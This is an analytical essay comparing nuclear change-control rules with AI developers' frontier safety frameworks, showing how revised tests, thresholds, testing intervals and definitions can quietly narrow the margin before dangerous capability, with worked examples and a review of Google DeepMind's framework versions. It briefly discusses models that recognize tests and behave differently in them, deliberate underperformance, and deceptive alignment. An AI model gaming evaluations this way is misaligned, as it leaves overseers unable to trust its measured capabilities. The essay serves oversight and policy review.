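The nuclear rule suggests a partial remedy. An operator may switch to an approved method only if it meets all the conditions attached to the approval. A developer could likewise count a test score only if investigators find no sign that the model recognizes tests and behaves differently in them. If they find signs, the developer would treat the model as over the threshold. But this condition depends on the investigators' ability to find such signs, and Collman and colleagues think the period in which a capability is detectable may be short or may not exist.

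### No authority approves the methods

Governments commonly decide how much nuclear risk is acceptable, and operators must prove to them that a plant is safe. Behrens and Özcan found that AI developers mostly govern themselves. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) discussed requiring licences to release the riskiest models, and possibly to develop them, since thieves can steal a model before release. The EU's AI Office can now investigate and restrict models, but it doesn't approve test methods in advance.

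Much of the nuclear criterion would work without an approving authority. An operator can adopt a changed method on its own if it judges that the results are conservative or essentially the same. Other changes go to the regulator. An AI developer could instead send those changes to outside reviewers and publish the old and new scores side by side.

The reviewers would need some independence from the company. Since version 3.2 of its policy, Anthropic has given its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve the company's choice of outside reviewers for Risk Reports, which makes it harder to choose a friendly one. This is still much weaker than a licence, because the reviewers cannot stop the company from using a new test.

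### When a better test scores a model further from danger

The nuclear criterion allows methods to change and requires review mainly when a new method makes the plant look safer. An AI rule would also need to allow changes, because AI tests go out of date quickly and a ban on changing them would do more harm than good.

Suppose a developer sets the dangerous level at a time horizon of 8 hours and the warning threshold at 2 hours, which gives a fourfold buffer. It then removes every publicly released task from its test suite, in case models have memorized the answers, and runs its current model, A, on both the original and the reduced suite. Later it trains a better model, B.

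| | Old suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Model B | 150 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Warning threshold | 120 minutes | 120 minutes |
| Alarm for Model B? | Yes | No |

The numbers are invented, but a fall of 40% is realistic. When METR left out its public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those tasks, and METR suspected that the drop mostly reflected how much a few tasks can affect the result.

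In the example, the developer has not changed its thresholds or its testing interval, but Model B no longer sets off the alarm. Measured on the old scale, the alarm now sounds at 200 minutes instead of 120, and the buffer has shrunk from 4 to 2.4.

The developer might reply that the old suite's scores were too high and the new ones are correct. In that case, the old alarm actually sounded at 72 minutes, so the true buffer has still shrunk by 40%, from 6.7 to 4. The old suite's inflated scores had added some caution that nobody had written down, and the more accurate suite removed it.

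#### Applying the nuclear exception

The new result is further from the limit, so it isn't conservative in the nuclear sense. Whether it is "essentially the same" depends on the margin of error. METR's confidence intervals often extend by a factor of 2 either way, and 60 minutes is within a factor of 2 of 100. When METR changed suites in January, its estimate for an early version of GPT-4 fell by 35%, from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes, but stayed inside the old interval of 2.5 to 10.3. A developer that used intervals like these as its margin of error could call most new suites essentially the same.

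Nuclear engineers have a much narrower margin in mind. In an example from Pietrangelo's draft, an operator runs the same method on a workstation instead of a mainframe, and the results differ by less than 1%. For AI, the closest equivalent is the variation between repeated runs of the same tests. METR's intervals are wider because they also account for how results would vary with a different choice of tasks.

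The developer could also argue that the new suite made no difference, since Model A is below the warning threshold on both suites. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission anticipated this argument and wanted to review changes of method that could affect whether a plant was acceptable if its results were right at the limit. For a model near the warning threshold, a 40% drop would determine whether it triggers the warning.

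The new suite therefore doesn't qualify for either exception, but the developer can still use it immediately by also lowering the warning threshold by 40%, to 72 minutes. Model B then triggers the warning on both suites. If the developer had derived the dangerous level from old scores, it would have to lower that too, to 4.8 hours, and get the change reviewed. A developer that thinks the old buffer was too large can argue separately for a higher warning threshold. This answers most of the objection, because the developer can use the better test without automatically delaying the warning.

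#### Where the conversion breaks down

The right conversion is harder to work out in practice, because a new suite can raise some models' scores and lower others'. METR's January revision lowered the estimate for another version of GPT-4 by 57% but raised GPT-5's by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes. METR considered the new suite an improvement and worth a "slight change in the quantity being estimated". That is reasonable for research on trends, but a developer with a threshold attached to the score needs to know how the change affects models near that threshold, so it should run both suites on several models, including its most capable one.

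Whether a correction is conservative can also depend on the success rate that a framework uses. METR's March correction lowered recent models' horizons at 50% success but generally raised horizons at 80%, so it would be non-conservative in a framework that uses 50% and conservative in one that uses 80%.

Scores on an old test suite can't be converted to scores on a new one once the old suite has become too easy. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, solved nearly all of Google's older hard cyber challenges and none of the newer ones. The objection is strong in this case, because the developer can neither rely on the old test nor show that the new one is conservative. It would have to set new thresholds from scratch, ideally before seeing how its next model scores.

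A developer can avoid this by introducing the new suite while its models still get different scores on the old one, though it may not have long to do so. METR's January suite had twice as many long tasks as the one before, but the latest models could already do most of the suite's tasks.

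## How a screener would recognize a narrowed buffer

When a company revises its safety framework, readers usually get the old and new texts but none of the test data. A screener, who might work for a regulator, an outside auditor or the company itself, still has to decide quickly whether the revision needs a full review. The screener only has to notice any change that could have narrowed the buffer, not prove that the buffer is now too small.

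Changes elsewhere in a framework can weaken the buffer, so comparing only the sentences about the buffer isn't enough. The draft nuclear guidance that Pietrangelo sent to the regulator gives an example. An operator adds heat load to a heat exchanger that has no safety role, and the cooling system can then no longer cool equipment that does have one. Similarly, changing an AI framework's definition of "model" or a footnote about trusted testers can indirectly affect the buffer.

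### Where to look

| How the buffer narrows | Passages to compare | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| The warning threshold moves up | Definitions, glossary, pass marks | Would every model that set off the old alarm also set off the new one? |
| The interval lengthens or comes to depend on events | Testing schedule, triggers for retesting | How much can a model grow before the next full round of tests? |
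| Elicitation weakens | Rules on prompts, tools and further training; the definition of a capability | Which techniques can testers now skip? |
| Tests or scoring change | Lists of tests, numbers of attempts and pass rules, often in reports on single models | What does the same model score under both methods? |
| A number becomes an adjective | Footnotes, tables, glossary | What value would now break the promise? |
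| The developer may reset the threshold | Response to an alarm, rules on updates | Who can move it, on what evidence, and whom must they tell? |
| Fewer models get tested | Scope, definition of a model, exemptions | Which models could now go without a full test? |
| The response to an alarm comes later | Rules on pausing and on preparing safeguards | What must the company finish before it goes further? |

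Raising the warning threshold shrinks the buffer D/W. Other changes leave the buffer the same size but give it more to cover. In the earlier formula, testing less often or on a narrower range of models raises growth between tests (G), weaker elicitation raises test error (E), and a slower response raises delay (R).

A developer may describe a change to its tests as minor, so a screener should ask for scores instead of a description of the change. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission made a similar point in its comments on the draft guidance, stressing that "essentially the same" applies to the results of a method and not to the change in the method.

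Pietrangelo also added a screening question about whether a change reduces redundancy, diversity or defence in depth. The same question is useful for AI tests. Suppose a developer has two independent tests for the same ability, and each misses a dangerous model 20% of the time. Both miss it 4% of the time. If the developer drops one test as redundant, the chance of a miss rises to 20%, even though the threshold on the remaining test is unchanged. Real tests often share the same weaknesses, so dropping one usually raises the chance of a miss by less than this.

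Numbers can easily be removed unnoticed because companies often put them in footnotes. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* gave its sixfold figure in a footnote, and deleting it would have left the main text's promise of a buffer unchanged.

### A longer interval with the same stated buffer

Suppose a framework has a sixfold buffer and requires new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute. A revision changes "fourfold" to "fivefold" and nothing else.

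| | Fourfold interval | Fivefold interval |
|---|---|---|
| Stated buffer | 6 | 6 |
| Highest level that a model just under W can reach by the next test | 4W | 5W |
| Factor left for test error, later improvements and delay | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Time to finish testing and stop training | 20 days | 10 days |
| Buffer that would leave a factor of 1.5 | 6 | 7.5 |

The times are for the hypothetical 120-day training run used earlier, which reaches the fivefold mark on day 50 and the dangerous level on day 60. Lengthening the interval by 25% therefore halves the time the developer has to react.

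The developer could have kept the old protection by lowering the warning threshold by a fifth, from D/6 to D/7.5. The screener should ask why it didn't. There may be a good reason, such as a new set of tests that takes one week instead of three. But on Anthropic's rough estimate that post-training improvements contribute a factor of about 1.3 every three months, a model could grow 6.6-fold between tests under the new interval, which exceeds the sixfold buffer.

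### When the dangerous level rises too

A screener who checks only D/W, the ratio of the dangerous level to the warning threshold, will miss a revision that raises both together. The table compares an invented framework with three possible revisions. The framework measures ability by the length of task a model can complete, and the comparison is based on that length doubling every four months.

| | Warning threshold | Dangerous level | Stated buffer | Buffer below the original dangerous level | Delay in the alarm |
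|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 hours | 8 hours | 4 | 4 | None |
| Revision A | 4 hours | 8 hours | 2 | 2 | 4 months |
| Revision B | 4 hours | 16 hours | 4 | 2 | 4 months |
| Revision C | 3 hours | 24 hours | 8 | 2.7 | 2.3 months |

Revision A is easy to catch because the stated buffer falls by half. Revision B delays the alarm just as much but leaves the ratio unchanged. Revision C also delays the alarm, although it looks like an improvement because the stated buffer doubles.

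If danger really begins at 8 hours and the developer tests every six months, all three revisions fail. A model just under the threshold in Revision B could handle 11-hour tasks by the next test, and one just under the threshold in Revision C could handle 8.5-hour tasks. Under the original framework, a model just under the threshold would reach only 5.7 hours.

Revisions B and C are reasonable if the developer has evidence that danger begins at 16 or 24 hours. The screener should therefore record the old and new positions of both levels as well as the ratio, and ask separately why each level moved.

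Where a framework defines the dangerous level only in words, the screener can instead imagine several specific models and check whether each would count as dangerous under the old and new versions. For example, in 2024 Google DeepMind set its highest level for AI research at a model that could automate the whole research process at a fraction of the cost of human labour. Its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) sets the corresponding level at a model that can do the work of any of Google's teams improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. A model that replaced such a team without saving money would count only under the newer wording, so in that respect the dangerous level has come down.

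The result is the opposite for cyberattacks. The 2024 framework had a separate level for a model that could fully automate opportunistic attacks on poorly defended organizations. Under version 3.1, such a model meets the threshold only if it adds expected harm "at severe scale". Attacks on thousands of small firms might add that much harm, but someone now has to argue that they would.

The baseline can also change. In a footnote to *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), Google DeepMind measured help with high-impact cyberattacks against what attackers could do with the AI tools of 2024. Since *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025), the company has measured it against what they could do without generative AI. This makes the level easier to reach, because help that attackers already had in 2024 now counts. But version 3.0 also left out a statement from version 2.0 that the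 company had chosen its critical levels to be conservative.

Sometimes the company removes a level, and the alarm for it disappears too. The 2024 framework had a critical level for autonomy, which a model reached if it could acquire resources and use them to run copies of itself. Google DeepMind dropped that level in version 2.0 and explained in a footnote that the new section on deceptive alignment covered most of the advanced risk. That section's level for basic stealth and awareness later became a tracked level, and version 3.1 doesn't provide an alert threshold for it. A screener who compared the first version with the latest would find that the alarm for autonomy had gone, though each revision looks modest on its own.

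### Version 1.0 against version 3.1

The full comparison of these two Google DeepMind texts gives the following answers.

| Question | What the texts show | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Has the warning threshold moved up? | At least sixfold below the critical level, then "marginally earlier" | Probably |
| Can a model grow more between full tests? | Fixed intervals, then no stated limit | Yes |
| Is elicitation weaker? | Narrower wording, but with a new mention of inference compute | Unclear |
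| Have the tests changed? | Neither version lists them | Unknown |
| Have numbers become adjectives? | Both sixfold figures have gone | Yes |
| Can the company reset the threshold? | It could add better tests, then could also move the threshold | More freely |
| Do fewer models get full tests? | "Our models", then new frontier models before outside release, with exceptions | Probably |
| Does the response come later? | Safeguards at the warning threshold, then possibly a decision at the critical level | Possibly |

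On elicitation, Google DeepMind originally counted the abilities a model would gain from "any reasonably foreseeable" fine-tuning and added software. It now seeks to assess systems that people "will likely" build with the model. An improvement with a 30% chance of appearing is foreseeable but not likely, so the old definition covered it and the new one might not. But version 3.1 specifically mentions inference compute, the computing power a model uses while working on an answer, which has become an important way to improve results.

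Whether a model must be retested depends heavily on what counts as a new model. Under version 3.1 of its framework, Google DeepMind treats two versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same initial training run. A later version needs a full assessment only if it meets the two conditions on capability and risk, so a company can improve a model for months through further training without having to do another full assessment. Version 3.0 mentioned checks for increased capability after pre-training or post-training runs, whereas version 3.1 mentions only post-training.

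The wording on updates in the glossary of version 3.1 is a more serious concern. Its only example of an improvement that calls for a full assessment is a version that reaches a critical level its predecessor had not. The lighter tests that may come first are likewise meant to confirm that a model "remains below" the critical or tracked level, not the alert threshold. If staff followed this wording literally, an update at 95% of the critical level could pass the lighter tests and avoid a full assessment, even though the alert threshold exists to catch such a model. The example may be badly chosen, and the company could well retest much earlier in practice.

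Google DeepMind can reset an alert threshold only if the model's risk is acceptable and the model is distant from the critical level. Elsewhere in the framework, the company deems a model's risk acceptable if the model has reached neither a critical nor a tracked level. Cyberattacks and manipulation have no tracked level, so in those domains any model that is distant from the critical level also has acceptable risk, and the decision depends only on what counts as distant.

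Even an expert reader may not remark on the new option to reset a threshold. frontierrisk listed six changes in version 3.1 and several possible improvements, and criticized the framework's reliance on internal judgement, but did not mention this option. It did note that version 3.1 was the only version Google DeepMind had published without a press release.

The timing of safeguards has also become less certain. In 2024, Google DeepMind said it would apply appropriate safeguards to models that reached the warning threshold. It still makes a response plan at that point, and most such plans will centre on safeguards. But under version 3.1, it may not choose specific safeguards until a model reaches a critical or tracked level. If those safeguards took two months to build and ability doubled every four months, the model's successors could be 1.4 times as capable by the time the safeguards were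 ready.

These texts show that Google DeepMind now makes weaker public commitments about its buffer than it did in 2024, but not that its actual buffer is smaller.

### What only internal documents could settle

It isn't clear whether Google DeepMind ever used a sixfold buffer. In May 2024 the company aimed to have its framework in operation by early 2025, and in early February 2025 it published version 2.0 without the figure. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that it had already used the framework to evaluate models such as Gemini 2.0, but that doesn't show whether it met the sixfold target. The company could also have kept the figure as an internal rule after removing it from the text.

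Some unpublished numbers probably exist. Version 3.0 no longer gave a figure for cutting attackers' costs, but Google still said in its Gemini 3 Pro report that its cyber tests were a way to estimate the average cost reduction for attackers. It had asked experts to estimate the cost of each stage of more than ten major attacks. Google also said in the report that it includes a safety margin for uncertainty when it decides whether a model may have reached a critical level. Version 3.1 does not mention that margin, so the company may be more cautious than its framework requires.

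A reviewer with access could settle most of the open questions with a few documents:

- a dated list of every alert threshold since 2024, with the reason for each change
- the growth in ability between one full assessment and the next
- scores for the same model on old and new tests
- the response plan written after each alert
- the decisions to release a model without a full assessment

The EU's AI Office is well placed to ask for these because companies must already report their safety margins to it. Other outsiders have fewer chances to find out. In 2024, Google DeepMind was exploring whether to alert outside bodies when a model reached a warning threshold. Under version 3.1 of its framework, it aims to inform governments if a model reaches a critical level and poses a material risk to public safety that safeguards have not dealt with. A company could follow that policy without telling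 outsiders about an alert or a reset.

### Narrowing without a new version

A buffer can also become inadequate between revisions of the framework, most obviously when progress speeds up. A screener should therefore recheck the arithmetic whenever estimates of the rate of progress change.

If Google DeepMind resets an alert threshold in an internal response plan, the published framework's wording and version number will stay the same. The nuclear regulator faced a similar problem in 1999, when the industry proposed letting operators screen out a change to a method if it did not affect the description in the safety report. In the comments that Pietrangelo answered, the regulator called this unacceptable because such descriptions are generally incomplete. An AI framework is much less detailed than a reactor's safety report, so unchanged wording is even weaker evidence that nothing has changed.

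Some definitions change in effect even when their wording stays the same. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind defined a critical level for AI research partly by comparison with the pace of progress in 2020–2024. Later versions refer only to "historical rates". Suppose progress ran at a steady pace in those five years and at twice that pace in 2025 and 2026, so that the seven-year average was 1.29 times the original pace. If a substantial acceleration still meant doubling the historical rate, progress would now have to reach 2.57 times the original pace instead of 2, and that figure would keep rising as more fast years entered the average.

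Models can also change in ways that make an unchanged test less reliable. thezvi reports that Gemini 4 Argon recognizes tests much more often than earlier Gemini models, with mixed evidence on how much this affects the results. Google's Argon report covers evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

For changes like these, a screener has to compare the reports on successive models. Four signs deserve a closer look:

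- An alarm stops sounding although the scores have risen.
- The score that sets off the alarm is higher than before.
- The company stops giving scores for a test without explaining why.
- The company compares its new model with a different predecessor.

Each can have an innocent cause. thezvi complained that Google compared Argon sometimes with Gemini 3.8 Flash and sometimes with Gemini 3.1 Pro, choosing whichever made Argon look better. The clearest case was sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its users, which has little to do with the buffer. But switching comparison models this way in dangerous-capability tests would make it hard to tell how much more capable a model had become since the last full assessment.

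### False alarms

A screener who treats every smaller number as a loss will sometimes be wrong. Better tests are the strongest reason for reducing a buffer.

Suppose a developer has a tenfold buffer to cover fourfold growth between tests, a twofold underestimate of ability in the tests themselves, and a 1.25-fold gain from later improvements. The developer then improves its elicitation, which reduces the underestimate to a factor of 1.25. It now needs a buffer of only 6.25, and it cuts its stated buffer from 10 to 7.

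With the old tests, a model set off the alarm when its measured ability was a tenth of the dangerous level and its true ability was 20% of that level. With the new tests, the alarm goes off when measured ability is a seventh of the dangerous level and true ability is 18%. The stated buffer has shrunk by 30%, from tenfold to sevenfold, yet the alarm comes slightly earlier.

This depends entirely on whether the tests have improved as much as the developer believes. If they still understate ability by a factor of 1.5, the alarm sounds at 21% of the dangerous level, later than before, and the developer needs a buffer of 7.5. A screener should ask for evidence, such as the results of an outside team's attempt to get higher scores from the same model. If that team raised the measured ability by more than 25%, the developer's estimate would be too optimistic.

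Faster safeguards or more frequent tests can also justify a smaller buffer, as long as the developer can show which allowance has fallen and by how much.

A commitment removed from a framework may have moved to another document. frontierrisk notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have published separate documents on how they comply with the law. A screener should check those documents before concluding that the company has dropped the commitment. The commitment may be weaker there if it covers only what a particular law requires.

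Screeners can tolerate a fair number of false alarms because companies don't revise their frameworks very often. Google DeepMind published four versions in the 23 months to April 2026. Fully reviewing each one would have meant about two reviews a year, a small burden compared with the consequences of missing a real reduction in the buffer.

A screener should not let improvements in one area cancel out losses in another. Version 3.1 has stronger security standards against insiders and well-resourced criminals, and it allows Google DeepMind to check models that are not at the frontier. Both are welcome, but neither gives an earlier warning that a frontier model is approaching a critical level for cyberattacks.

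### When neither version gives a number

If neither version gives a number, a screener should usually record the buffer's size as unknown, and should not conclude that it is unchanged. If anything that affects the buffer has changed, the screener should send the revision to full review.

A screener can tell that protection has weakened without knowing whether it is now inadequate. Suppose a company moves from testing every three months to every six, without changing its undisclosed warning threshold or dangerous level. If ability doubles every four months, growth between tests rises from 1.7-fold to 2.8-fold. The margin left for everything else is the buffer divided by that growth, so it falls by about 40% whether the buffer is threefold or thirtyfold.

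This reasoning fails if the company defines its warning threshold by its purpose, as Google DeepMind does, because the threshold should fall when assessments become less frequent. By that definition the buffer is always large enough, so the screener has to check whether the company actually lowered the threshold, and by how much.

If the screener cannot tell whether the buffer narrowed or widened, they should record that and ask the company for the old and new positions of both the warning threshold and the dangerous capability level. The company may have good security reasons not to publish the scores, but it can give them to a regulator or an outside reviewer in confidence. If it has no figures to give, the reviewer should not accept a claim that the buffer is still adequate, since nobody has measured it.
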